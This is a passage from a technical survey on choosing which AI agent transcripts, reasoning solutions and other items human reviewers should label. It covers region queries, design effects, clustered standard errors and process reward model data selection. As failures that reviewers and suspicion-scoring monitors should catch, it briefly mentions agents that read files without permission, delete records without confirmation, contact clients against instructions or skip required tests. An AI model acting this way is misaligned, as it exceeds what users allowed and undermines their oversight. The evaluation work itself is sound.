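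For points on a plane with a straight boundary between passes and failures, Kontonis and colleagues draw two lines that divide the points into four parts of about equal size. The boundary can cross at most three parts, so at least one contains only passes or only failures. Asking whether each part is all passes, and then whether it is all failures, takes at most eight questions and labels about a quarter of the points. Repeating this on the remaining points labels all 1,024 points in a set with no more than about 200 questions, or a million points with about 400.

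These savings require failures to follow a simple rule. If 3% of the developer's 10,000 transcripts fail independently, their labels contain about 1,940 bits of information. A yes/no answer gives at most one bit, so 200 questions could not label the whole pool, whichever regions the developer chose. Questions about large regions would also provide little information, because almost every region of more than 100 transcripts would contain a failure.

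### What could make a region answer cheap

Reviewers can check some regions at a glance. *Robust Interactive Learning* (Balcan and Hanneke, 2011) gives the example of an expert who needs a picture of a house and can scan a screen of images for one much faster than label every image. A transcript of 65,000 tokens doesn't fit on a screen, but its final answer might. If an agent has tried the same arithmetic task 50 times, a reviewer can scan a column of 50 answers and spot the odd one. But scanning the answers won't reveal that an agent reached the right one by reading a file it had no permission to open.

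An expert who knows the rules may be able to label a region without reading any transcripts. For example, they could decide from policy whether every run that deletes a customer record without confirmation is a failure. A program can then find the matching transcripts, if it can recognise a missing confirmation. The region needs a description that a person can understand, which a ball in an embedding space normally doesn't have.

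Answers from general knowledge create another difficulty, because the expert considers all possible cases while the developer only needs the ones in the pool. A single imagined exception is enough for a "no", even if every actual transcript in the region fails. Kontonis and colleagues discuss this problem with a language model as the labeller, since the model has no information about which items are in the pool. They still obtain efficient methods for intervals, boxes and straight boundaries. For straight boundaries in *d* dimensions, however, the number of queries grows roughly with *d*³ instead of *d*, and *d*³ is a million when *d* is 100.

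A language model could also read every transcript in the region and report whether any of them fails, which uses computing time instead of reviewer time. But if the model wrongly flags 1% of good transcripts, and its errors are independent, it has a 99% chance of flagging at least one in a region of 500 good ones. It would therefore almost always report a failure in a region that size, whether or not there was one.

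The 2024 results assume that every answer is correct. Kontonis, Ma and Tzamos examine what happens when some labels are wrong in *Active Classification with Few Queries under Misspecification*. They write that with 10% of labels flipped at random, a query about more than ten items will almost always return an exception and so be uninformative. This is slightly too pessimistic for the smallest regions, since the chance of at least one false failure in a group of good transcripts is 65% with ten transcripts, 88% with 20 and 99.5% with 50. They also cite a proof that, at a noise rate η, about 1/η ordinary labels can replace each region query. At 10% noise, region queries therefore reduce the number of queries needed by at most a factor of about ten.

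Their remedy is to ask about counts, for example "Do at least 60 of these 500 transcripts fail?" With these *threshold queries*, the number of questions needed to learn a straight boundary again grows only slowly as the target error shrinks, even if the noise rate varies between items up to a known limit. If an adversary can choose which labels are wrong, this advantage disappears, even for the simple problem of finding one special item.

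Rare failures are still hard to see with threshold queries. If reviewers get 10% of verdicts wrong, a group of 500 good transcripts will have about 50 apparent failures, and a group of the same size with a true failure rate of 3% will have about 62. Chance moves these counts by about seven either way. An exact count also requires a verdict on every transcript in the group. Kontonis and colleagues note that approximate averages would be enough for their method with straight boundaries. Reviewers could estimate these averages from random samples, but the developer would then be paying for individual labels again.

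### A separate classifier for each part

Browsing and coding runs may fail for such different reasons that no simple classifier works well on both. In *Adaptive Region-Based Active Learning*, Cortes, DeSalvo and colleagues (2020) handle such differences by dividing the input space and training a separate classifier in each part. Their algorithm, ARBAL, works on a stream of items instead of a fixed pool.

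ARBAL has two phases. In the first, it requests a label with a probability that depends on how strongly the candidate classifiers disagree about the item. It also considers every split of the current region by a cut-off on one feature. For each split, it estimates how much using the best classifier on each side would reduce error compared with using the best single classifier, then subtracts an allowance for chance. It makes the best split only if the remaining gain exceeds a threshold γ (unrelated to the majority margin above). In the second phase, the regions stay fixed and ARBAL runs ordinary active learning in each one, discarding classifiers that do badly.

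The algorithm keeps all the candidate classifiers until it has finished splitting. Cortes and colleagues explain why with a square in which the true boundary is a zigzag. The best single straight line is close to the diagonal, so an ordinary method would soon discard lines that slope differently. If it then split the square into left and right halves, it would already have discarded the best line for each half, which is horizontal.

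If ARBAL ends up with *K* regions after *T* items, then with high probability its error is at most

*R** − γ(*K* − 1) + √(32*K*σ ÷ *T*) + 16*K*σ ÷ *T*

Here *R** is the lowest error that any single candidate can reach on the whole space, and σ grows with the number of features, the maximum number of regions and, slowly, the number of candidates. With *R** = 12%, γ = 1% and four regions, the first two terms give 9%, so with enough items the algorithm can do better than the best single candidate.

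The other two terms are very large for a small project. In their experiments, Cortes and colleagues used ten features, at most 20 regions and 3,000 candidates. With those settings and 10,000 items, the third term is about 12.6, although an error can't exceed 1. Cortes and colleagues call the theoretical allowance for chance overly conservative and used a much smaller one in the experiments, so the proof doesn't cover the version they tested.

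Cortes and colleagues tested that version on 25 two-class datasets, with 50 repetitions each. In most cases it had lower error than the same active learning method without regions, margin sampling on the whole space, and a method that split the space at random. Splitting on single features also worked better than splitting by clustering on most datasets, which is a reason not to assume that the clusters in an embedding are the best way to divide the pool.

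If no split is good enough, ARBAL keeps a single region and does no better than the ordinary method, despite requesting more labels. The splitting phase lasted up to 800 items, and the algorithm requested labels for 50% to 90% of them. A full phase would therefore use 400 to 720 labels, well over the developer's 200. A random sample of 200 labels would also contain about six failures, which would have to be divided among four separate classifiers.

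### Labelling part of an image

Researchers have tested partial labelling most thoroughly on images. In *semantic segmentation*, a model assigns a class such as "road" or "car" to every pixel, and labelling a whole image by hand takes a long time. Methods often divide the image into *superpixels*, small patches of similar neighbouring pixels. Each patch usually belongs to one class, so the annotator labels it with a single click. *ViewAL* (2019) notes that fixed rectangles usually contain several classes, so annotators would have to trace the boundaries between them. ViewAL marks the unlabelled pixels as "ignore" so that the model doesn't learn to treat them as background.

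A patch's score depends on how the method combines its pixels' uncertainties. *Active Learning with Context Sampling and One-vs-Rest Entropy for Semantic Segmentation* (Wu, Marquez-Neila and colleagues, 2024) found that scoring patches by their highest pixel uncertainty instead of the average improved the overlap between predicted and true areas by 3 percentage points. Suppose a background patch of 256 pixels touches the edge of a surgical tool. Five pixels at the edge have an uncertainty of 1 and the others 0.02, so the average is 0.04. A patch inside the tool where every pixel has an uncertainty of 0.3 would rank above the background patch by the average, but below it by the maximum. Using the maximum therefore also selects patches around an object, from which the model learns where the object ends.

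*Region-level Active Detector Learning* (Laielli, Biamby and colleagues, 2021) compares labelling whole images, regions and single objects for object detection. Its satellite image tiles contain 20.6 objects on average, and the most crowded has over 500. Labelling whole tiles uses most of the labelling budget on buildings and cars. Labelling one object at a time avoids this, but the annotator has to keep switching between scenes, and the model may treat unlabelled objects nearby as background.

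Their method, ReAL, builds a region from an uncertain object and nearby objects that look different from it:

region score = uncertainty of the first object + Σ uncertainty of each neighbour × (1 − its similarity to the first)

If the first object has an uncertainty of 0.9, and its one neighbour has an uncertainty of 0.8 and a similarity to it of 0.25, the region scores 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.75 = 1.5. A neighbour that looks the same as the first object would add almost nothing, and the method leaves out any neighbour with a similarity of 0.5 or more.

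The researchers started with 1,500 labels and added 1,500 in each of four rounds. They measured average precision on a 100-point scale, counting the box that a model drew around an object as correct if it overlapped the true one sufficiently:

| How the method chose | Whole tiles | Single objects | Regions |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 2.4 | 3.7 | 3.7 |
| By entropy | 3.7 | 3.1 | 4.4 |

All the scores are low because the models had so few labels. With entropy, regions reached 3.2 after one round, slightly more than single objects reached after four. This took 3,000 labels instead of 7,500, the 60% saving that Laielli and colleagues report. But single objects chosen by entropy are a weak baseline, since choosing them at random gave 3.7. Regions beat that score by 0.7 points, and repeated runs of each method typically varied by 0.2 to 0.4. Regions also gave no benefit when chosen at random.

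Regions were more clearly useful for finding rare objects. In the ten rarest categories, labelling regions raised the share of examples labelled from 20% to 40%, compared with a rise to 31% for both whole tiles and single objects chosen by entropy. On COCO, which contains less cluttered, everyday photographs and has more evenly represented categories, regions and single objects both scored 3.3. Laielli and colleagues counted labels rather than annotation time, so their results don't show how much time annotators save by switching scenes less often.

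### From images to transcripts

Agent transcripts resemble the crowded satellite tiles in some ways. They are long and much of their content is repetitive, for example when an agent retries the same failed search 30 times. If a full review of a 73-message run takes 25 minutes, reviewing a five-message excerpt takes about 1.7 minutes at the same reading speed. A reviewer could then review about 2,900 excerpts in the time needed for 200 full reviews. If the reviewer also needs five minutes for each excerpt to understand the task and what has happened so far, the number drops to about 750.

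A good unit for review can be given a single label, as a superpixel can. A tool call together with the agent's stated reason and the result usually forms such a unit, but a fixed block of 1,000 tokens may not, because it can contain the end of one action and the start of another. The choice of unit also matters when annotators label the names of people and places in text. *Focusing on Potential Named Entities During Active Label Acquisition* (2021) uses the sentence as the unit of annotation because whether a word is a name depends on its context.

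The choice between maximum and average also matters for transcripts. Suppose a monitor gives one action in a 73-message run a suspicion score of 0.9 and every other message 0.02. The average is 0.03, lower than in a run where every message scores 0.1, even though the single action is a better reason to review the run. Searching by action avoids this problem because it uses each action's own score. The experience with object boundaries suggests showing reviewers a few ordinary steps next to the suspicious one, which would also give a classifier examples of similar but acceptable actions.

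When a reviewer labels only part of a transcript, the developer should record the rest as "not reviewed", just as segmentation methods mark unlabelled regions "ignore". A span without mistakes doesn't show that the run passed, because there may be a mistake elsewhere. A bad step doesn't always mean the run failed, either. For example, an agent may delete the wrong file, notice and restore it. If the labels are for a classifier of whole transcripts, the developer needs a rule for combining step labels, and some full reviews to check that rule.

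The biggest difference from images is that the relevant context may be far away. An annotator can easily see the area around a superpixel, but the message that explains an agent's action may be 60 messages earlier. Without that message, a reviewer may mark a correct action as a failure, such as deleting a folder when the user requested it in message 3. The reviewer may also miss a real failure, such as an ordinary email to a client sent after the user said in message 2 not to contact anyone. Steps in a mathematical solution also depend on earlier ones, but the whole solution is usually short enough to show.

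Selection makes false alarms more common, because a method that looks for suspicious spans will pick many that are suspicious only out of context. Some failures don't appear in any span. If an agent never runs the tests the user required, each of its actions may be correct, and a reviewer can notice the omission only by checking the whole run against the instructions.

A practical display would show the user's request, any standing rules and the selected steps, with the full transcript one click away. A model could summarise the messages in between, but it might leave out an important instruction. Reviewers should also be able to answer "need more context" instead of guessing.

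The developer can measure how often missing context changes the verdict by having one reviewer judge 30 spans in this display and another judge the same spans after reading the full transcripts. The full readings use 15% of the 200-review budget, and the short ones take additional time. If six verdicts differ, the disagreement rate is 20%, with a 95% interval of about 8% to 39%. Some of those differences will be ordinary disagreement between reviewers, so a third person should read the six cases and decide whether missing messages caused each difference.

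## How dependence among items changes the benefit

A reviewer who labels one attempt at a task also learns something about the other attempts. Two labels are *dependent* if knowing one changes the probability of the other. The developer can use labels to predict unread transcripts only because of this dependence, but it also means that 200 labels can contain much less evidence than 200 independent observations.

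### Where dependence comes from

| What the items share | Example |
|---|---|
| Task | Fifty runs stumble over the same ambiguous instruction |
| Prompt or template | Twenty tasks built from one template use a date format that the agent misreads |
| Episode | The agent misreads a file at step 10, and steps 11 to 30 rely on the mistake |
| Footage | Two ten-second clips start five seconds apart, so half of each clip is the same |
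| Checkpoint (a saved version of a model) | One checkpoint can't use the calendar tool, so it fails on many unrelated tasks |
| Reviewer | A strict reviewer fails transcripts that others would pass |

A transcript usually belongs to several of these groups at once, and the groups differ in size. A task may have 50 runs, while the whole pool may come from one checkpoint. If one checkpoint produced the whole pool, even reviewing every transcript would not show how the next checkpoint would perform.

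### Why selection needs dependence

Suppose the 10,000 transcripts are independent and each has the same 30% chance of failing. Reviewing any 200 of them then shows whether those 200 failed but leaves the other 9,800 as uncertain as before, so no selection method can do better than choosing at random.

Now suppose the pool consists of 50 groups of 200 transcripts, and all transcripts in a group have the same label. If the developer can see the groups, 50 reviews settle the whole pool. Random drawing finds new groups quickly at first and then slows down. When *j* groups are still unseen, finding another takes about 50/*j* draws on average, so reaching all of them takes about

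50/50 + 50/49 + … + 50/1 ≈ 225 draws

The label efficiency is therefore about 4.5×. Fifty random reviews would reach only about 32 of the groups.

Selection helps even more when groups are small. If a group has only 10 transcripts, 200 random reviews will miss it about 82% of the time, while a method that can identify the group can cover it with one review.

Most real groups lie between these extremes. The correlation *r* between two labels in a group is 0 if they are independent and 1 if they always agree. If a share *p* of all runs fail, seeing one run of a task fail raises the chance of failure for another run of that task from *p* to *p* + *r*(1 − *p*). Seeing the first run pass lowers that chance to *p*(1 − *r*). With *p* = 30% and *r* = 0.5, the chance is 65% after a failure and 15% after a pass.

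If the developer reviews one run per task and copies its verdict to the other runs, the share of wrong copies is

2*p*(1 − *p*)(1 − *r*)

Copying has an error of 21% in the example, lower than the 30% error from predicting "passes" for every run. At *r* = 0.2, copying has an error of 34%, which is worse than predicting "passes" for every run. Copying helps only when the correlation exceeds 0.29 at a 30% failure rate, or 0.48 at a 3% failure rate.

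### How dependence shrinks the evidence

Suppose reviewers label *n* transcripts in groups of *m*, and the developer wants the average failure rate. Each label has variance *v*, and two labels from the same group have covariance *rv*. The variance of the average is the sum of all variances and covariances divided by *n*². There are *n* variances, and each label has *m* − 1 partners in its group, so

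variance of the average = [*nv* + *n*(*m* − 1)*rv*] ÷ *n*² = (*v* ÷ *n*) × [1 + (*m* − 1)*r*]

If *n* labels are independent and each has variance *v*, their average has variance *v* ÷ *n*. When the labels come from tasks with *m* runs each, and labels within a task have correlation *r*, that variance is multiplied by 1 + (*m* − 1)*r*, called the *design effect*. With 20 tasks, 10 runs of each and *r* = 0.5, the design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.5 = 5.5, so the 200 reviews give about as much precision as 36 independent ones. If 30% of the runs fail, the 95% margin of error for the failure rate is about 15 percentage points instead of 6.

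Even small correlations matter when groups are large. If five reviewers read 40 transcripts each and the correlation *r* within each reviewer's verdicts is 0.05, the design effect is 2.95, and the 200 reviews carry about as much information as 68 independent ones. *LearnLM* (2024), a study of AI for education, had the same experts assess each system several times. It used hierarchical regressions, which model the repeated ratings, to avoid overstating the certainty of its results.

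Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025), in *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, measured how strongly runs of the same task agree. They used the intraclass correlation, which equals *r* here:

*r* = variance between tasks ÷ (variance between tasks + variance between runs of one task)

In tests that ran most models 64 times on each question, the correlation between results on the same question ranged from 0.30 to 0.77 on GAIA, a benchmark of tasks that need reasoning and tools. It ranged from 0.50 to 0.71 on 50 questions from FRAMES, which tests retrieval from several documents. Over the GAIA range, 200 reviews, 10 for each of 20 tasks, would give about as much information as 25 to 54 independent reviews.

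On all three difficulty levels of GAIA, repeated runs of the same task were more correlated for GPT-5 than for the older GPT-4o. On the hardest level, GPT-4o had a correlation of 0.30 and an accuracy of 6.6%, while GPT-5 had a correlation of 0.63 and an accuracy of 44.2%. Mustahsan and colleagues treat a high correlation as a sign of reliability, but for a developer buying reviews, it also means a second run of the same task adds less information.

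The measured correlation also depends on how the items are grouped. *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026) groups runs by the agent's configuration and reports that differences between configurations account for 39.4% of the variance in scores across three tasks. The calculation first removes each task's average score, because differences between tasks would otherwise count as differences between configurations and inflate the figure.

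For a fixed number of runs, the average is more precise with more tasks and fewer runs of each. In an example from Mustahsan and colleagues, dividing 400 runs among 100 tasks, with four runs each, gives a standard error 68% lower than dividing them among 10 tasks, with 40 runs each. The example assumes a correlation of about 0.83 between runs of the same task, which is higher than any they report, but the reduction would still be 65% at a correlation of 0.5.

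Dependence can improve precision if reviewers sample every group. Suppose the pool has 50 runs of each of 200 tasks, and reviewers read one random run per task. Differences between tasks then add no error to the estimate for this pool, and its variance is (1 − *r*)*v* ÷ 200. With *r* = 0.5, the estimate is as precise as one from 400 runs drawn at random from the whole pool. For predicting the failure rate on new tasks, however, the 200 reviews are only as precise as 200 independent reviews, because the developer has seen only 200 tasks.

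### Clustered standard errors

The design effect formula needs equal groups and a known correlation. *Clustered standard errors* need neither. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends them for language-model evaluations with related questions:

clustered error = √[naive error² + (1 ÷ *n*²) × Σ (*s*_i − average)(*s*_j − average)]

Here *s* is an item's score, and the sum runs over all ordered pairs of different items in the same group. A pair adds to the error if both scores are above average or both are below. If scores in a group are unrelated, the products roughly cancel and the clustered error is close to the naive one.

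Suppose reviewers read 10 runs of each of 20 tasks, and every run fails on six tasks and passes on the other 14. The naive standard error of the 30% failure rate is 3.2 percentage points. The clustered standard error is 10.2 points, the same as for 20 independent observations.

Miller calculated both errors for Anthropic models on three benchmarks. DROP and RACE-H ask several questions about each passage of text, while MGSM contains the same maths problems in several languages. Squaring the ratio of the two errors gives the design effect, and from it the equivalent number of independent questions:

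| Benchmark | Questions | Groups | Clustered ÷ naive error | Equivalent independent questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP | 9,622 | 588 | 3.05 | about 1,030 |
| RACE-H | 3,498 | 1,045 | 1.10 | about 2,890 |
| MGSM | 2,500 | 250 | 1.88 | about 710 |

The MGSM result corresponds to a correlation of about 0.28 between versions of the same problem. Groups hardly matter on RACE-H, so a developer can't tell from the presence of groups alone how much they reduce precision. *Bayesian multilevel multivariate logistic regression for superiority decision-making under observable treatment heterogeneity* (2022) likewise notes that visible groups in a clinical trial did not necessarily mean that patients' outcomes were dependent. But in its simulations, methods that ignored real dependence produced too many false positives.

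Analysts still often leave out error bars, according to *evalci* (2026), which presents a software library for calculating them. But clustered standard errors are unreliable when there are few groups. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) argues against using the usual normal approximation with fewer than a few hundred data points, citing a tool-use benchmark with 20 questions as one example.

Rare failures make this problem worse. If all 200 runs across 20 tasks pass, both formulas give an error of zero. With 200 independent runs, the failure rate could still be as high as 1.5% at 95% confidence. If runs of the same task always agree, the developer effectively has only 20 observations, and the rate could be as high as 14%.

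### Groups the developer can't see

A selection method can use only the dependence that it can detect. Suppose the developer sorts the transcripts from the same pool of 50 groups into 50 clusters by topic, but topic is unrelated to the true groups. One review per cluster then reaches about 32 groups, the same as a random draw. If half the groups fail and the developer, believing that the 50 reviews covered the whole pool, copies each label to its cluster, about half of the copied labels will be wrong.

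Hidden groups of related items also make error bars too narrow. Suppose the developer reviews one run of each of 200 tasks and treats them as independent, but the tasks come from 20 templates, 10 from each. If the correlation between tasks from the same template is 0.2, the design effect is 2.8, and the 200 reviews give about as much information as 71 independent ones. Grouping tasks by template in the error formula would reveal this, if the developer has recorded which template each task came from.

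Ailem, Marazopoulou and colleagues (2024), in *Examining the robustness of LLM evaluation to the distributional assumptions of benchmarks*, looked for dependence among the prompts in four benchmarks. For each prompt, they listed the scores of 8 to 14 models. They shuffled each model's scores across prompts, which kept its average but removed any dependence between prompts. The real lists resembled one another significantly more than the shuffled ones did. Weighting prompts to account for this dependence changed scores by up to 10% and moved models by up to five places in a ranking of 14.

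Text similarity explained some of these links, but Ailem and colleagues think weaknesses shared by the models were the more likely cause. An embedding of the prompts could therefore miss important groups. The developer could try the same approach on agents by running several checkpoints on each task and grouping tasks that the same checkpoints tend to fail. This requires an automatic verdict for each run, which may be unreliable for the failures that people need to review. Recording the task, template, checkpoint and reviewer for every transcript is easier and reveals many groups directly.

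### Related runs in training and test sets

Dependence can also make a classifier look better than it is when information about the tasks leaks from the training set into the test set. Suppose 30% of runs fail, the outcomes of runs of the same task have a correlation of 0.77, and the developer splits the labelled runs at random into a training set and a test set. If reviewers labelled many runs per task, most test runs will share a task with a training run. A classifier that recognises the task and repeats the verdict of one training run will be right about 90% of the time. On a new task there is no verdict to repeat, and always predicting "passes" would be right only 70% of the time.

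The usual remedy is to put all runs of a task in the same set. If tasks share templates, the developer should keep all tasks from a template together. If the items are clips or individual steps, the developer should keep all items from an episode together.

A leak can also change which selection method appears best. If a method selects one run of every task for labelling, each test run shares a task with a labelled run, so the method scores well even if the classifier learns nothing about failures in general. A method that concentrates on fewer tasks could score worse on the leaky test even if its classifier learns to recognise failures on new tasks.

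A random split is appropriate if the classifier will only label the remaining runs of the same tasks. The classifier can then legitimately use the task to predict the verdict, and a test on new tasks would underestimate its performance. However, if runs of the same task have a correlation of 0.5, 100 test runs from 10 tasks still provide only about as much information as 18 independent runs.

### Labels that are useful only together

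The work on agent runs described above measures how strongly the runs depend on one another, but it does not test whether selecting by group saves reviews. Methods exist for selecting or training when items depend on one another, but the experiments in the three papers below used data such as images, news stories and physical simulations, not agent transcripts.

As the EPIG example showed, greedy selection can overlook labels that are useful only in combination. *Near-optimal Bayesian Active Learning with Correlated and Noisy Tests* (Chen, Hassani and Krause, 2016) studies this problem. It distinguishes the *target*, which the developer wants to know, from the *root cause*, which determines the labels. For example, the target might be which team must fix a fault, and the root cause might be the exact bug. Labels are independent once the bug is known, but they are still dependent if only the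 team is known, because several bugs can belong to the same team.

In their "treasure hunt" example, the target is a number with, say, 1,024 possible values, and a hidden switch is on or off. The available questions are:

- whether the switch is on
- what each of the number's ten binary digits is, although the answers are reversed if the switch is on
- whether the number is one particular value, with a separate question for each of the 1,024 values.

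Asking about the switch and then the ten digits always finds the number in 11 questions. But the switch alone gives no information about the number, and neither does a digit answer while the switch is unknown. A greedy method that maximises information about the number therefore skips these questions and checks one value at a time, which takes about 512 questions on average. With *n* root causes, greedy selection needs about *n* ÷ (4 log₂ *n*) times as many questions as the best strategy.

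Seeking information about the root cause instead would work here, but it can fail elsewhere. Suppose 999 of 1,000 possible bugs belong to one team and one belongs to another, and each test checks for one bug. A single test for the second team's bug shows which team is responsible. A method that tries to identify the exact bug does not prioritize that test, so it may need about 500 tests.

Chen and colleagues propose a method called ECED, which focuses on telling apart root causes that have different targets:

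1. Link every pair of root causes with different targets, and give each link a weight equal to the product of their probabilities.
2. For each possible question, calculate how much of the total weight the answer would remove on average. An answer reduces a root cause's weight if that root cause made a different answer more likely.
3. Subtract an allowance for noise, so that a question with a purely random answer scores zero.
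4. Ask the question with the highest score, update the probabilities and repeat.

In the treasure hunt, asking about the switch removes 75% of the total weight, while asking about one value removes about 0.3%. ECED therefore selects the useful questions first.

The noise allowance matters because ordinary probability updates also shrink the weights when an answer is random. In one example from Chen and colleagues, a method without the allowance gives a coin flip a score of 0.18 and a perfectly reliable test 0.112. A developer using that method could send transcripts to reviewers who were guessing.

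ECED comes with a guarantee. If the best strategy needs *k* labels to reach a somewhat lower error, ECED reaches error δ within a number of labels proportional to

*k* ÷ (1 − 2ε)² × [log(*kn* ÷ δ) × log(*n* ÷ δ)]²

Here ε is the highest noise rate of any test. For the treasure hunt with δ = 5% and no noise, the squared term alone is about 19,000, so the guarantee has no practical use with 200 reviews. The guarantee also assumes two possible answers, known probabilities and noise that doesn't depend on the root cause.

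The experiments were more encouraging. In one simulation, Chen and colleagues selected from about 16,000 questions to find which of six economic theories best explained a person's risky choices. ECED did much better than a method that tried to identify the exact root cause, though a simpler version that didn't allow for noise did about as well. On a preference task with 20 possible targets, ECED beat all the other methods, and with almost noise-free answers it reached zero error after about 12 questions. On two small classification datasets, which are closer to the developer's problem, it was only competitive with the standard methods.

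### Training on labels that a model chose

Active learning creates some dependence of its own, because each label changes the classifier and therefore the next choice. Kalkanli, Imbiriba and colleagues (2025), in *Dependency-aware Maximum Likelihood Estimation for Active Learning*, argue that training should allow for this. Ordinary maximum likelihood looks for the parameters that make the observed labels most probable. Their method adds a term for the choice of items:

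objective = Σ ln P(label given the item) + Σ ln P(choosing the item given earlier labels)

If the method selects by entropy, the extra term favours parameters that leave the classifier uncertain about the items it selected.

They compared this with ordinary training on seven datasets, using four ways to turn entropy scores into a selection and repeating each experiment eight times. After 100 labels, they report average relative gains in accuracy of 6% for batches of one, 8.6% for batches of five and 10.5% for batches of ten, or about 2, 4 and 4 percentage points. One of the larger gains was on Reuters news stories, where accuracy rose from 47% to 55% with one of the selection rules and batches of one. The ordinary training also used actively selected labels, so the results don't show an advantage over random selection.

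Correcting for dependence is also a doubtful explanation for the gain. The Iris dataset had a pool of only 110 flowers, so after 100 labels every method had selected almost all of them. Yet with batches of ten, the new training method gained 4 to 14 points on Iris, more on average than on any other dataset.

The derivation also has a problem. The selection rule in each round used that round's parameters, which are already known. The probability of choosing an item therefore doesn't depend on the parameters now being estimated, and the extra term should drop out. The method may instead help by discouraging overconfidence. Comparing it with label smoothing, a standard way to reduce overconfidence, would help test this explanation.

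### Spreading out a random sample

Independent random draws can leave gaps and clumps. *Pivotal sampling* spreads the sample out without changing any item's chance of selection. Shimizu, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *Improved Active Learning via Dependent Leverage Score Sampling*, use it to choose data points for regression.

The method gives each item a selection probability and arranges the items in a tree, with similar items on neighbouring branches. It then pairs items up the tree. If the two probabilities in a pair, *p*₁ and *p*₂, add up to 1 or less, one item takes the combined probability and moves up, while the other drops out. The first item is the one that moves up with probability *p*₁ ÷ (*p*₁ + *p*₂). If the sum exceeds 1, one item enters the sample and the other moves up with the remainder.

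Suppose A and B are similar, C and D are similar, and each of the four items has a 50% chance of selection. When A is paired with B, one item's selection probability rises to 1 and the other's falls to 0. The same happens with C and D, so the sample always contains exactly one item from each pair. Independent draws with the same initial probabilities would include at least one item from each pair only 56% of the time.

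Shimizu and colleagues set the probabilities by *leverage scores*, which are higher for items with unusual features. They tested the method by fitting polynomials to the results of physical and chemical simulations. The table shows how many simulation results each method needed to get within 10% of the best possible error:

| Problem | Independent sampling | Pivotal sampling | Efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
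| Oscillator, two parameters | 924 | 450 | 2.1× |
| Heat equation | 814 | 442 | 1.8× |
| Surface reaction | 903 | 492 | 1.8× |
| Oscillator, three parameters | 3,121 | 1,943 | 1.6× |

Both methods used leverage scores, so the efficiency comes from spreading out the sample rather than from the choice of probabilities. Shimizu and colleagues prove an improvement for polynomials in one variable, but for linear models in general they prove only that pivotal sampling needs at most the same order of labels as independent sampling.

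They also caution that spreading out the sample may not help when the data have many dimensions and the sample is small, because almost any sample is then already spread out. That could limit its value with transcript embeddings. But the developer can instead build the tree from recorded groups, joining runs of the same task before joining different tasks. If there are 200 tasks with 50 runs each, and every transcript has a 2% chance of selection, the probabilities within each task add up to 1, so the 200 reviews include exactly one run of every task. The developer can also use the reviews to estimate the failure rate, because every transcript's chance of selection is still known.

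## Choosing reasoning solutions to train step-level reward models

A step-level reward model, usually called a *process reward model* (PRM), scores every step of a solution, while an *outcome reward model* scores only the solution as a whole. If a ten-step solution goes wrong at step 4, an outcome label shows only that there is a mistake, while step labels also show where it is.

Outcome labels in mathematics often require no human work, because a program can compare the final answer with the known one. Step labels take more effort because somebody has to follow the argument. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) lists three common sources of step labels: human annotators, automated judges and *rollouts*, in which a model continues the solution many times from a given step. The step's label is the share of continuations that reach the right answer. Rollouts need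 no annotators, but they take a lot of computation and work only if the right answer is known.

### Convincing wrong answers

*Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023) describes how OpenAI collected about 800,000 human step labels on 75,000 solutions to mathematics problems. Annotators marked each step positive, negative or neutral. In the main phase they stopped at the first negative step, so a solution with an early mistake took little time to label.

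The main phase had ten rounds:

1. A language model wrote many solutions to each problem.
2. The current PRM scored them, and a program checked their final answers.
3. Annotators received the highest-scoring solutions among those with wrong answers.
4. The researchers retrained the PRM on all the labels so far.

A solution's score is the product of the probabilities that its steps are correct. If the PRM gives each of ten steps a probability of 0.99, the solution scores 0.90. If its final answer is wrong, at least one step contains a mistake that the PRM missed. The training loss for each step is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the PRM gave to the true label. This is 4.6 for the mistaken step and 0.01 for a correct one, so a single label can change the model a lot. Labelling a solution with an obvious error would change the PRM little, because it already gives the bad step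 a low probability.

Uncertainty sampling would skip this solution, because a probability of 0.99 has an entropy of only 0.08 bits. Checking the answer identifies confident mistakes that can't be found from the PRM's scores alone.

One solution that misled the trained PRM answers a problem about two bags, each with one ball of each of five colours. Alice moves a random ball to Bob's bag, Bob moves a random ball back, and the problem asks for the probability that the bags end up with the same contents. The solution correctly counts 30 outcomes but finds only five favourable ones, so it answers 1/6. Bob's bag then holds two balls of the colour Alice moved, so there are ten favourable outcomes and the answer is 1/3. A program can reject 1/6 immediately, but an annotator has to find the counting error.

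Because of this selection, only 13.2% of the solutions labelled in the main phase reached the right answer, although 74.1% of the labelled steps were correct. The finished PRM picked a solution with the right answer for 78.2% of 500 held-out problems, with 1,860 solutions per problem to pick from. That figure doesn't measure the benefit of choosing solutions this way for labelling, because collecting a second set of human labels on randomly chosen solutions for comparison would have cost too much.

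### The 2.6 estimate

Lightman and colleagues tested selection in a smaller experiment, with the large PRM in place of human annotators. They trained a small PRM, the selector, on one solution per problem and used it to score 1,000 more solutions per problem. Of the solutions they chose, 80% were the wrong-answer solutions that the selector rated most convincing. The other 20% were the most convincing of the rest, right or wrong, which kept the training set from being almost all wrong answers. They then trained a new small PRM on the large PRM's labels for the chosen solutions.

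*Let's Verify Step by Step* compared process reward models (PRMs) trained on selected solutions with PRMs trained on uniformly drawn ones. A large PRM labelled both sets. Each trained PRM was then used to pick one of 500 solutions to every test problem. From the slopes of lines fitted to the two sets of results, the paper estimated that selection was about 2.6 times as data-efficient. The ratio of slopes equals label efficiency only if both trends are straight lines that start from the same point, so 2.6 summarises a trend and doesn't apply to every accuracy target.

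The measured benefit of selection also includes the whole benefit of the automatic answer check. The experiment didn't test ranking solutions by score alone, so it can't show how much of the reduction in human labeling depends on knowing which answers are wrong.

Using a model as the annotator could have raised or lowered the measured benefit of selection. The large PRM labelled a step as wrong if it assigned the negative label a probability above 20%, and it may have missed some of the subtle errors that are more common in the selected solutions. People also make more mistakes on hard items, as the annotators hired by Totakura and colleagues did. Nobody knows whether the 2.6-fold gain in data efficiency would hold with human labels.

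The largest selected set, with 200 of the 1,000 available solutions per problem, fell slightly below the trend. The researchers suggest that selecting such a large share of the pool reduced diversity and limited the gain. Generating a larger pool could help, but theory suggests that this could take a lot of computation. *When Can Unlabeled Data Pools Replace Membership Queries?* (Sharma, 2026) studies classifiers with a straight boundary and error-free labels. Under mild conditions on the data, a big enough pool keeps the number of labels close to the theoretical minimum. But the pool the method needs grows exponentially with the number of dimensions, even for evenly spread data.

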